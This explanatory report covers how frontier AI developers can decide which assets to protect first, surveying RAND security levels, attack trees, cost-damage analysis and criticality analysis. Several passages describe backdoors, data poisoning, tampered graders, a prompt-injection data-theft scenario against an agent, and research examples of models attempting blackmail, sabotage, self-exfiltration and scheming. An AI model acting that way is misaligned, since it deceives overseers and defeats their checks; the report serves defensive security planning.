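# Deciding what to protect first in frontier AI development: weights, data, compute, evaluations and oversight tools

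## What a frontier AI developer has to protect, and from whom

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has assets that outsiders would like to steal, alter or disable. An asset is anything in the development pipeline whose theft, alteration or loss would do harm. The most obvious is the finished model, but assets also include the datasets used to train it, the chips it runs on, the know-how that made it cheaper to train, and the tests and records that support any claim that it is safe to use.

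No company can protect all of its assets against every attacker. To decide which to protect first, it has to know where each asset fits in the process of building a model, what depends on it, and how capable an attacker it is planning for.

### From raw data to a running model

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, divides the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment and operation. Its overview, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, lists four inputs to everything that follows: algorithms, data, skilled people and compute (chips and the energy to run them).

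Developers start by collecting data. They scrape text from the public web, buy collections from vendors and generate synthetic examples. The asset to protect is the training data and the record of where it came from. A developer never has complete control over the data because, as *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out, much of it comes from public sources or commercial aggregators.

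In pre-training, a large cluster of chips trains the model to predict that data. The cluster is an asset, and so are the company's algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. The run also produces checkpoints, saved copies of the model at successive points in training. Post-training then turns the text predictor into something usable. Developers show the model examples of good answers and use a scoring system to reward it for better ones, so whoever controls the examples and the scoring controls much of the model's behavior.

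Evaluation comes next, although in practice developers move back and forth between training and testing. The assets at this stage are the test sets, test environments, graders and result stores that developers use to measure the model's abilities and behavior. We call these evaluation infrastructure.

At release, the company loads the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, onto servers that customers and staff reach through an interface. RAND singled out the weights because they are the result of everything spent on developing the model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough compute to run it. Once the model is in use, people supervise it with oversight tools, which include monitors, logs, access approvals, halt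 systems and audit records. They use the same tools to supervise staff and the models the company uses for its own research.

A weakness at one stage usually spreads to others. The guide's chapter on development, *Securing the AI Lifecycle: Develop*, warns that flaws from training can pass into the released product. Eleven of the fifteen families of security controls in RAND's overview, including access control and logging, apply at all four stages.

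### What a safety claim stands on

A developer's grounds for believing that its model is safe are the hardest asset to see. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines assurance as determining whether a system performs as intended, and alignment as making or modifying an AI so that it meets the intended behaviour, goals and values. Alignment assurance is therefore the evidence, and the reasoning from it, that supports a claim that a model behaves as its developers intend. A developer that sets out this reasoning formally has written a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Casper and colleagues note that risk assessments now determine whether companies can release systems that cost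 billions of dollars, so a lot of money depends on this evidence.

A company might state that its new coding model does not sabotage the code it writes, based on a test in which testers gave the model thousands of tasks and found no sabotage. If someone had altered the grader to pass everything, or edited the stored scores afterwards, the company would see the same result whether or not the model sabotaged code. This is why RAND recommends that developers check both the test data and the model's code for tampering during evaluation.

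A test result also has to apply to the model people are using. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, divide any such claim into two parts, that some configuration passed the test and that the system people now use is that configuration. Even when the first part is true, the second can be false, because providers change weights, prompts and filters without changing the model's public name. In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually eager to agree with its users after a training update, and the company rolled the change back within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis also collected 69,600 observations of the configuration label that OpenAI attaches to its answers, covering six model names over two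 months. None of the names, including those of dated "snapshots", kept a stable enough configuration.

A developer can check more easily than an outsider that the released model is the one that was tested, because it can compare a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the tested checkpoint with a hash of the released one. That comparison is only as trustworthy as the machine that runs it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes running it inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip, and rates the technology as very close to ready for production. Outsiders may one day be able to check without the developer's help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes early techniques for detecting significant changes to weights through the public interface alone, but researchers do not yet understand the limits of these techniques well.

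Last, the training record has to be accurate, and it can be wrong even without an attacker. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, lists several such cases. In the most recent, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of its Mythos model's chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to the function that assigns rewards in training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anyone who treated those chains of thought as evidence of the model's intentions, believing the reward function had no access to them, was relying on a false record.

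Securing an evaluation does not make its results reliable if the test itself is weak. Casper and colleagues report that when the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo could draw no reliable conclusion about its alignment, even though no tampering was involved. A good test run on an insecure system is no more reliable, and the evaluator may have no way to tell that anything is wrong.

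*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for not following older safety-critical industries, which use the safety case throughout a system's life. If that criticism is right, the chain from claim to training record must stay intact for as long as the model is in use, so checking it once at release is not enough.

### Theft and tampering

Information security protects three properties, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an AI example of a threat to each. Confidentiality means secrecy, and a thief who copies model weights breaks it. Integrity means freedom from unauthorised change, and an attacker breaks it by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. Availability means that a system works when people need it, and an attacker can break it by flooding a data centre with traffic until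 it can no longer serve users.

Banerjee and Aarne think that market incentives are enough to protect availability, because outages cost revenue. They think confidentiality is getting more attention and integrity gets too little. Their point about availability seems right for products that customers pay for, but it is less convincing for a monitor or a halt system, because no customer would notice if it failed.

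The difference between confidentiality and integrity matters a great deal for alignment assurance. If a foreign state copies the weights of a thoroughly tested model, it breaches confidentiality but does not alter the developer's own copy, so the test results for that copy are as accurate as they were before the theft. The harm may still be severe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likens stolen weights to openly released ones, potentially without any of the mitigations. The thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so any part of the safety case that relies on monitoring or usage limits does not cover the stolen copy.

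An attacker could also change the model instead of copying it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work and tends to show up in ordinary performance tests, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. A subverted model could pass every test its developer runs, leaving the developer with favourable but misleading evidence. If the attacker used data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data to change how the trained model behaves, there would be no altered code to find.

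These categories can overlap. Stealing a secret set of test questions breaches confidentiality, but it also makes the test results less reliable, because anyone who has the questions can train a model to pass.

### Grading attackers and defences

How much protection an asset needs depends on who wants it. RAND sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attackers of the same-numbered grade. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions and applies them to research secrets. Each grade's budget is a ceiling for a single operation.

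| Attacker grade | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with some limited professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
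| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; insiders have access but far less money and skill | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people from varied professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
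| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The wording becomes less certain towards the bottom of the table, going from "likely" to "could plausibly claim". OC4 is not a rare capability, since the leading states can each mount more than 100 operations of that size a year.

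RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, who rated how feasible each known method of attack was for each grade of attacker. Starting from those ratings, it assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it guards against. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state grades, so the lower levels are better supported. RAND describes the grades as thresholds along a continuum. It also warns against estimating the cost of a state's attack as if the state were starting from nothing, because a state has already paid for most of its tools and can reuse them.

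A company can choose different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for SL4 on its weights and SL2 on its research secrets because it thinks attackers want the weights more. RAND's 2024 work covered only the theft of weights, not integrity or availability, and the 2026 extension is also about secrecy. Reaching SL3 for weights therefore shows little about how well a company's test results would withstand tampering.

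### The insider, human or not

A disgruntled researcher has a tiny fraction of a crime syndicate's resources but already has the access that the syndicate would need to gain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that RAND put both in OC3 because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. A company at SL2 therefore has no strong basis for claiming that it could withstand an attack by its own staff.

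AI systems now do some of the work that requires insider access. According to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, an Apollo Research memorandum addressed to the US government, an insider risk has authorised access to information, networks or other critical resources and takes actions that can do damage, intentionally or not. Neither condition requires a human, but most existing insider programmes refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. Apollo Research concedes that its examples of misconduct, such as blackmail, sabotage and attempts by models to copy out their own weights, come mainly from research settings and do not show how models will behave in ordinary use.

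The concept also applies inside a developer's own offices. Casper and colleagues observe that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. A model whose alignment is in doubt may therefore have access to the systems that produce the evidence about it. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents as a class of attacker alongside nation-states, human insiders and terrorist organisations.

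An AI system can also do the damage of an insider without being misaligned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention internal coding assistants that may show restricted research to employees who don't have permission to see it. It is unclear where an AI insider belongs on the OC scale, because the grades are based on people, time and money, and none of these transfers easily to software that can run in many copies on the company's own chips.

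### Why some assets must come first

Protection takes money and staff time, and it slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe levels 1 and 2 for research secrets as ordinary good practice with little burden. Researchers begin to notice at level 3, where they can no longer use personal devices or removable storage for their work. Level 4 adds networks with no outside connection and strict rules on foreign travel, and level 5 ends remote work on the protected research and adds living quarters on site. The experts behind these levels largely agreed that strong measures were necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the expense in a given company.

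*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services, as the paper discloses, but the gap it describes between commercial and public interests is an ordinary one, because much of the harm from a stolen or subverted model would fall on people other than its developer.

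OpenAI offers the clearest example of security work slowing research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited a recent security incident and early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, the reward-driven part of training, on its latest models intended for release while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold, according to a passage from the announcement quoted by Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm.

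A developer has to decide which assets to protect first, and past incidents are a poor guide. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024. Policy attention is a worse guide. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) describes how it focused on training data around 2017 and has since moved to model weights, at the risk of neglecting assets that are not the current focus. RAND's levels do not settle the order either, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not rank the measures within a level and leave that choice to each organisation.

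## How attack trees work

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into sub-goals joined by AND and OR, down to single steps. Security analysts use it to find the routes to an asset that an attacker would prefer, which helps them decide what to defend first. The method grew out of fault trees, which safety engineers draw to trace how a machine could fail. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) dates the first security version to 1991 and counts more than 30 related methods since then.

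### Opening a safe

The best-known account is *Attack Trees* by the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999), which uses a physical safe as its example. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is the root, at the top of the tree. Below it are four ways to achieve that goal: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it opens easily later. Some of these break down further. For example, an attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner, perhaps with a bribe. The steps that the analyst does not break down further are the leaves.

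An attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR node, but all of the branches below an AND node. For instance, to overhear the combination, an attacker has to listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

The analyst puts values on the leaves only and calculates everything above them. The rule depends on the question.

| Question | At an OR node | At an AND node |
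|---|---|---|
| Is the attack possible? | Yes, if any branch is possible | Yes, if every branch is possible |
| What does the cheapest attack cost? | The cheapest branch | The sum of the branches |
| How much skill does it need? | The least demanding branch | The most demanding branch |
| How long does it take, one step after another? | The quickest branch | The sum of the branches |
| How likely is success, if the attacker tries everything? | For two branches, p + q − pq | p × q |

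Schneier also used the safe to test a countermeasure. If the attacker has no special equipment, the cheapest attack is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Suppose the owner pays that person more, which raises the bribe to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker switches to the next cheapest route, hiring thugs to make threats. Adding $60,000 to the bribe therefore adds only $40,000 to the cost of the cheapest attack. A patent application that Schneier filed in December 1996 lists security budget allocation as one use of attack trees.

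The same reasoning can show that a popular defence is nearly useless. In Schneier's tree for the email encryption program PGP, the length of the encryption key hardly matters, because an attacker has many easier ways to read the message, such as recording what the victim types. Which branches matter also depends on the attacker. A bored graduate student probably won't resort to bribery or blackmail, so an analyst worried only about such attackers can ignore those branches.

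The probability rules also assume that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the odds of success at another. Suppose two steps both depend on the same stolen password and need nothing else, and the attacker has a 0.4 chance of getting it. If the steps are alternatives, the OR rule gives a 0.64 chance of success. If the attacker needs both, the AND rule gives 0.16. The correct answer is 0.4 in both cases, so wrongly assuming independence can make a system look weaker or stronger than it is. An AI developer that keeps its training cluster, test results and logs behind the same administrator accounts would break this assumption.

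### What counts as an attack

Schneier's article does not precisely define what a tree means, and Mantel and Probst (2019) note that other researchers criticised it for this ambiguity. Mauw and Oostdijk supplied a definition in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005). They define a tree's meaning as a set of attacks, where each attack is a collection of leaves that together reach the goal. One of their examples has three ways into a building: steal the key and open the door, force the lock and open the door, or pick the lock and open the door. Two analysts may draw different trees for this example, but the trees have the same meaning if they yield the same three attacks.

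Later work narrows the list to minimal attacks. A minimal attack is a set of steps that succeeds and contains no smaller set that would also succeed. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives the example of a thief who wants a PIN code. The thief can steal a notebook that contains it, or can intercept transactions and break weak encryption. Doing all three would also work, but that attack is not minimal because stealing the notebook is enough. Extra steps never spoil a successful attack in these trees, so the minimal attacks determine all the others. They also show where one defence would help most. If a step appears in every minimal attack, blocking it blocks them all. Reliability engineers have importance measures for ranking components on a similar basis.

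Under Mauw and Oostdijk's definition, an analyst can work up from the leaves to find the cheapest attack, the most damaging attack and the least skill an attack requires. This method cannot give the cost of defending against every attack, which is the figure a developer with a limited budget would most like to have.

The method is unsound for this question because two trees that mean the same thing can give different totals. In the building example, suppose it costs 5 to block any one of the four steps. If an analyst draws "open the door" once, joined by AND to the three ways of dealing with the lock, the total is 5, since securing the door stops every attack. If another analyst draws the three attacks separately, each costs 5 to stop and the total is 15.

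Steps that appear in more than one place also complicate other calculations. If an attacker needs two branches and one stolen account serves both, adding up the branches counts the account twice. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues call a diagram "tree-structured" only if it has no shared steps. They prove that finding a minimal attack is NP-hard when steps are shared, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They convert the diagram into a more compact form called a binary decision diagram, which can still become exponentially large but usually does not.

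### Adding the defender

A plain attack tree can represent defences only as changes to the values of its leaves. *Attack–Defense Trees*, by Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, adds defence nodes, which can sit at any level. A defence can have a counter-attack below it, which can in turn have a further defence.

Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, work through an attack on a server. An insider needs two things, a connection to the internal network, which costs 100 euros, and a colleague's login details, which cost 200. Stealing the server outright costs 400. An outsider could also attack over the network, but a firewall blocks that route. To find the attacker's lowest cost, the analyst removes the blocked branch and compares the other two:

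min(100 + 200, 400) = 300 euros.

This figure assumes that the firewall works. Kordy and colleagues calculate each player's costs in that player's worst case, which for an attacker is that every defence holds. So a defender who treats the 300 euros as a safety margin is relying on the firewall being configured correctly.

The probability example drops that assumption and gives every action, including the firewall, a 0.4 chance of success. The insider route then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and theft of the server with probability 0.4. The outsider route, which the cost calculation left out, succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, because the attack has to work and the firewall has to fail. An attacker who tries all three routes has about a 0.62 chance of succeeding at least once, while one who can try only one would steal the server. The analyst has to decide which attacker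 to plan for.

Kordy and colleagues found in their case studies that people often ask such questions too loosely. An analyst can't answer "What are the costs of this scenario?" without specifying whose costs to count, whether to use the minimum or the average, and whether the attacker can reuse a tool bought for an earlier step.

The defender has costs too. In *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) write that earlier work on these trees measured only the attacker's side. They calculate a trade-off curve showing the highest cost the defender can force on the attacker at each level of defensive spending. In their example, the two possible attacks cost 5 and 10. One defence costs 4 and stops the cheaper attack, and another costs 8 and stops the more expensive one.

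| Defences in place | Defender pays | Cheapest remaining attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| Against the cheaper attack | 4 | 10 |
| Against the dearer attack | 8 | 5 |
| Both | 12 | None |

In the third row, the defender wastes 8 because the attacker still uses the cheap route. Copae and colleagues drop that row, and the other three make up the curve. How far along the curve the defender should go depends on how much they stand to lose, which the curve does not include.

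The methods were tested on randomly generated trees of up to 325 nodes. In the worst case, each additional defence doubles the number of points on the curve, although most real curves should have far fewer points.

### The most damage for the money

A developer can use cost-damage analysis to estimate how much harm an attacker with a given budget could do. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) uses a factory as an example. A cyberattack costs 1 unit and stops production, which does $200,000 of damage. The attacker can instead break in, at a cost of 2, and plant a bomb, at a cost of 3. The break-in does $10,000 of damage by itself. Together, the two steps also destroy a robot worth $100,000 and stop production, bringing the total damage to $310,000.

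An attacker with a budget of 2 can do at most $200,000 of damage, through the cyberattack. With a budget of 3, the attacker can also carry out the break-in, which brings the total to $210,000. Causing the full $310,000 of damage requires a budget of 5.

Unlike most earlier methods, this one counts the damage from attacks that never reach the root. Robbers who blow up a cash machine and get no money have still destroyed the machine. Similarly, intruders at an AI developer who reached the stored test results but failed to change them might still force the company to rerun its tests.

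The results change when steps can fail. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga give the cyberattack a 0.2 chance of success, the bomb 0.4 and the break-in 0.9. The expected damage falls to $40,000 for the cyberattack and is $117,000 for the break-in and bomb together. The cyberattack still does much more expected damage per unit of cost, but a well-funded attacker now has more reason to choose the physical route.

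Cost-damage analysis is hard to compute. It contains the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of objects that fits within a weight limit. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga use this to prove that the analysis is NP-complete, even for true trees with no shared steps. No known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree.

The paper does give a method for true trees that is usually fast. Starting at the leaves, it keeps a list at each node of the combinations of steps worth considering, and drops any that cost at least as much as another and achieve no more. To judge what a combination achieves, the method records both the damage it does and whether it reaches the node, since one that reaches the node may cause more damage higher up. If the method compared only cost and damage, it would discard the bomb alone, which costs 3 and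 does no damage because the attacker cannot get it inside, and would then miss the $310,000 attack.

In their experiments, this cut the computing time from several hours to less than a tenth of a second. In the worst case, the time still grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step costs and damages twice as much as the one before, every combination is worth keeping, and 20 steps give more than a million combinations. For diagrams with shared steps, they use integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, but only where every step is certain to succeed. They left open the case with both shared steps and uncertain success, and a realistic model of an AI company would probably have both.

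### Uses in AI so far

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest application of attack trees to AI agents. Its method starts with an impact scenario, such as the theft of customer records, and breaks it down into the objectives an attacker must achieve, the general techniques for each objective, and the specific places in the system where each technique could work. For each place, analysts rate the likelihood as low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and the existing controls. An objective takes the highest rating among the ways to achieve it, because the attacker will choose the easiest, and the scenario takes the lowest rating among its objectives, because the attacker needs them all. Analysts then combine the scenario's likelihood with the severity of its impact.

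The test case is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, browse the web and send messages. A small business uses it to help with customer support, and a malicious customer tries to make it reveal other customers' records. The attacker has to both manipulate the model and get the data out. With the default settings, the risk scores 9, or "very high". Cutting off network access for the commands the agent runs leaves the score at 9, because the agent can still send data out in emails and chat messages. These routes are branches of an OR, so closing one achieves little while an equally good one stays open. The score falls to 3, "moderate", only when the business also restricts who can receive email and removes suspicious links from the agent's replies.

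MATRA also includes scenarios with no attacker. In one, the agent makes a mistake while updating a database and corrupts customer bookings. Giving the agent read-only access reduces the risk from 6 to 3.

An attack tree starts with a goal, so the analyst has to go back over the system for each new goal. In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of the chip company Intel start with the assets instead. They work out what each weakness in the system would let an attacker do to those assets, then look up which attacks that makes possible. The analyst can reuse the results when a new kind of attack appears.

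They list eight types of AI asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (the settings for a model's design and training), the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, and the results of that validation or monitoring. The last two concern evaluation. They also replace confidentiality, integrity and availability with nine more specific abilities. For example, they split confidentiality into reading an asset in full, reading part of it, inferring its properties indirectly, and observing when someone uses it.

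The account of dependencies is probably the most useful part for an AI developer. Someone who can change a training dataset at will can also influence the model trained on it, though usually with less control than they have over the data. Similarly, manipulating validation results can influence which settings developers choose next. An ordinary attack tree can include these connections, but only if the analyst thinks of them.

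Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) deals with a different danger, that of people losing control of the AI systems a company uses for its own research. It sets out pathways to that outcome at two levels of detail. The map applies to a highly capable, misaligned system that a company has deployed for AI research and that is inclined to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue goals its developer did not intend. It covers only pathways in which the AI carries out the actions itself. The announcement of the map includes no costs or probabilities for these pathways. Apollo Research says that work on mitigations will follow.

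None of these works contains a scored attack tree for a whole frontier laboratory. MATRA scores one assistant in one small business, and the other two don't score a laboratory. RAND's expert ratings of ways to steal weights are closer in subject and resemble the values on a tree's leaves, but there is no tree to combine them. A developer may well have a scored tree, and would have good reason to keep it private because it would show an attacker the easiest way in.

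### Guessed values, missing branches and attackers who adapt

The numbers on the leaves are usually guesses. Schneier expected them to come from painstaking research, but few organisations have good data on what it costs to bribe their staff. Van hamme and colleagues limit the problem by using only three grades and recording each rating so others can check it.

Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024) take the values in *How hard can it be?* from MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of techniques that attackers have used in real campaigns. If attackers used one technique in 77% of campaigns to get login details and another in 2%, a company should probably worry more about the first. They warn that this measures how often attackers use a technique, not how often it works. The database also covers only campaigns that someone noticed and made public, and few of those involve the theft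 of frontier models.

Rough values can be good enough. In the server example, the attacker's minimum stays at 300 euros as long as stealing the server costs at least that much, so an analyst who put the theft at 400 could be wrong by 100 euros without changing the result. Researching a leaf is much more worthwhile if its value could change which route is cheapest. A harder problem is that costs vary between attackers. A state that already has its tools may pay very little for a step that would cost a criminal group a lot.

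A tree can also leave out attacks that nobody thought of. Schneier acknowledges this and recommends passing the tree to other people for additions, possibly over several months. Van hamme and colleagues agree that a tree is limited by what the analyst knows, but argue that its structure makes gaps easier to repair, because a new technique has an obvious place to go and the analyst can see which scenarios it affects. Neither reply helps with an attack that is still unknown. However, a missing alternative can only lower the true minimum cost, so if the steps in the tree are priced correctly, its result is the most that an attacker would have to spend.

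The objection that attackers adapt is harder to answer. In their probability model, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga assume that the attacker pays for all the steps in advance, tries them all at once and gets only one attempt at each. A real intruder tries something, sees what happens and then decides how to spend the remaining money. Both researchers acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work.

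Other versions of the method each cover part of the problem. Copae and colleagues let the attacker see the defences before choosing an attack, so their version accounts for attackers who adapt to a fixed set of defences. *The Attacker Does not Always Hold the Initiative*, by Horne, Mauw and Tiu, distinguishes the attacker's choices from those made by an active defender or determined by circumstances. Dynamic trees can require steps to happen in a particular order, but a 2022 review by Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues found no efficient general way to analyse dynamic trees that also have shared steps.

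## How criticality analysis ranks components

Criticality analysis starts with the parts of a system, whereas an attack tree starts with an attacker's goal. The analyst works out how much damage each part's failure or subversion would do to the organisation's goals, then ranks the parts by that damage, regardless of how likely it is.

Risk differs from criticality because it also counts likelihood. Suppose a company keeps the only copy of its payroll records on a disk that hardly ever fails. The risk of losing the records is low, but the disk is highly critical because the company can't pay its staff without it. Analysts keep the two ideas apart for a practical reason: they can often work out the consequences of a failure from the design of the system, but the likelihood of an attack depends on people whose plans they can only guess at.

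In *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (NIST IR 8179), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues (2018) set out a method for ranking components by criticality. They developed it by reviewing dozens of older methods, including medical triage and hazard analysis, as Paulsen, Feldman and Witte (2018) explain in a short summary, *Putting First Things First*. An organisation can use the ranking to decide where to put safeguards and which assets to analyse for risk in detail.

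### From an organisation's goals to its components

The method has five processes. After setting the procedure, the organisation works down from its goals to its systems and their components, then back up to check the results.

| Process | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| A. Set the procedure | Laws, strategic plans, risk strategy, budgets | A written procedure |
| B. Analyse the programme | The procedure, goals, project and contingency plans | A map of the work and a baseline criticality level for each workflow |
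| C. Analyse systems | The critical workflows, existing infrastructure | A baseline level for each system |
| D. Analyse components | The critical systems, design documents, parts lists | A baseline level for each component |
| E. Review everything | All the baseline levels, lists of safeguards, risk assessments | Final levels for systems and components |

Paulsen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary organisation that is replacing its inventory software. In Process A, the project manager finds that the organisation has no procedure for criticality analysis and asks a business analyst to write one. The procedure covers the scope, assumptions and roles, and the events that should trigger a new analysis, such as the discovery of a vulnerability.

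Process B covers the programme, meaning any set of objectives and the activities that serve them. The team collects the programme's goals and adds several unwritten security and safety goals. It then maps the work and finds four workflows, which cover expensive technology, other expensive assets (such as property), raw materials, and changes to equipment. For each activity, the team considers five operating states: stopped, impaired, normal, faster or more productive than normal, and working but with unintended extra results. It ranks the workflows by how vital they are to the goals and how badly the abnormal states would affect them.

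An analyst who considered only what happens when a component stops would miss the last of the five states. In a second example, planners of an imaginary city consider a parent taking a child to day care. They rate the impact as moderate if the child doesn't go, because a parent has to stay at home, and as moderate to high if the child arrives on time but carries an infection, because the whole centre may have to close. A model with a backdoor is in a similar state, since it does its normal work and something else as well.

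In Process C, a systems architect works out which systems the most critical workflows depend on. The inventory database and the application staff use to change it both get a high rating. In Process D, engineers repeat the analysis for the components of those two systems. A cloud provider hosts the database, so the engineers have to rely on the provider's documents. When a supplier won't reveal enough about a component, Paulsen and colleagues suggest testing it extensively, getting assurances in the contract, or assuming it is critical and adding safeguards. AI developers that rent computing power or buy training data have the same options.

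In Process E, the people who did the earlier work come together to trace how the failure of each component would spread upwards and to list the safeguards that protect it. In the inventory example, they find that a fault in one part of the application could spread through the organisation's wider business software. They also find that some components with low ratings feed data into that software, where a wrong entry would do serious damage, so they raise those components' ratings.

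The team takes likelihood into account only at this stage, when it considers how well the safeguards work and applies any information about threats and vulnerabilities. A component's final level may therefore reflect both how much its failure would matter and how likely that failure is. One of the suggested scoring systems keeps these separate by using two digits. The first, from 1 to 5, is the baseline level, and the review adds the second, from 0 to 9, without changing the first.

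Paulsen and colleagues advise organisations to rate only a few components highly. In general, no component should rank above the most critical system it supports, and no system above the most critical workflow it supports. These limits make the ratings depend heavily on the goals chosen in Process B. If an AI developer listed only product launches as goals, its evaluation infrastructure would probably get a low rating, because the company could launch a model without it. The rating would be much higher if the goals included having sound evidence that the model is safe.

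### Failure modes and criticality numbers

Criticality analysis comes from an older engineering method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). A failure mode is one way a part can fail. For instance, a valve can stick open or stick shut, with very different results. The best-known version of FMECA is a US military standard for equipment, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The method later spread to civil aviation and nuclear power, according to *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*, a guide from IEEE, the engineers' professional body.

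Engineers list every failure mode they can predict for each part. They trace each failure's effect on the part, the next level up and the whole system, then assign it one of four severity categories based on the worst potential result. Category I is catastrophic and covers deaths or the loss of an aircraft or ship. Category II covers severe injury or damage that makes the mission fail. Category III covers minor injury or damage that delays or weakens the mission, and Category IV covers faults that only require an unscheduled repair.

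The Department of Defense defines criticality as a combination of consequence and frequency, so its "criticality" is close to what this report calls risk. Engineers with good failure data calculate a criticality number for each failure mode:

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, t is the operating time, α is the share of the part's failures that take this form, and β is the chance that such a failure causes the loss in question. In the standard's example, a part fails 7.2 times per million hours and the mission phase lasts one hour. Two of its failure modes are in Category II and account for 30% and 20% of its failures. Each has a 0.5 chance of causing the loss. In failures per million hours, their criticality numbers are:

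0.5 × 0.3 × 7.2 × 1 = 1.08

0.5 × 0.2 × 7.2 × 1 = 0.72

The part's Category II failures together give it a criticality number of 1.80 for that category. The remaining 50% of its failures are in Category IV, which engineers count separately so that a large number of trivial faults can't make a part look dangerous.

The result looks more precise than it is. The engineers multiply the part's basic failure rate, only 0.10 per million hours, by 72 to allow for how and where the part operates and how well it is made. The Department of Defense warns that criticality numbers rest on subjective judgements and are useful only for setting relative priorities. Engineers without failure data can instead plot severity against five levels of likelihood, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely".

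The standard excludes software, and an AI developer has no failure rate per million hours for events such as an employee taking a bribe. The list of failure modes and their effects is still useful without these numbers if it is ready early enough to inform the design. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the greatest criticism of the method has been its limited use in improving designs, mainly because engineers did the analysis too late or in isolation from the design work.

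### Birnbaum importance

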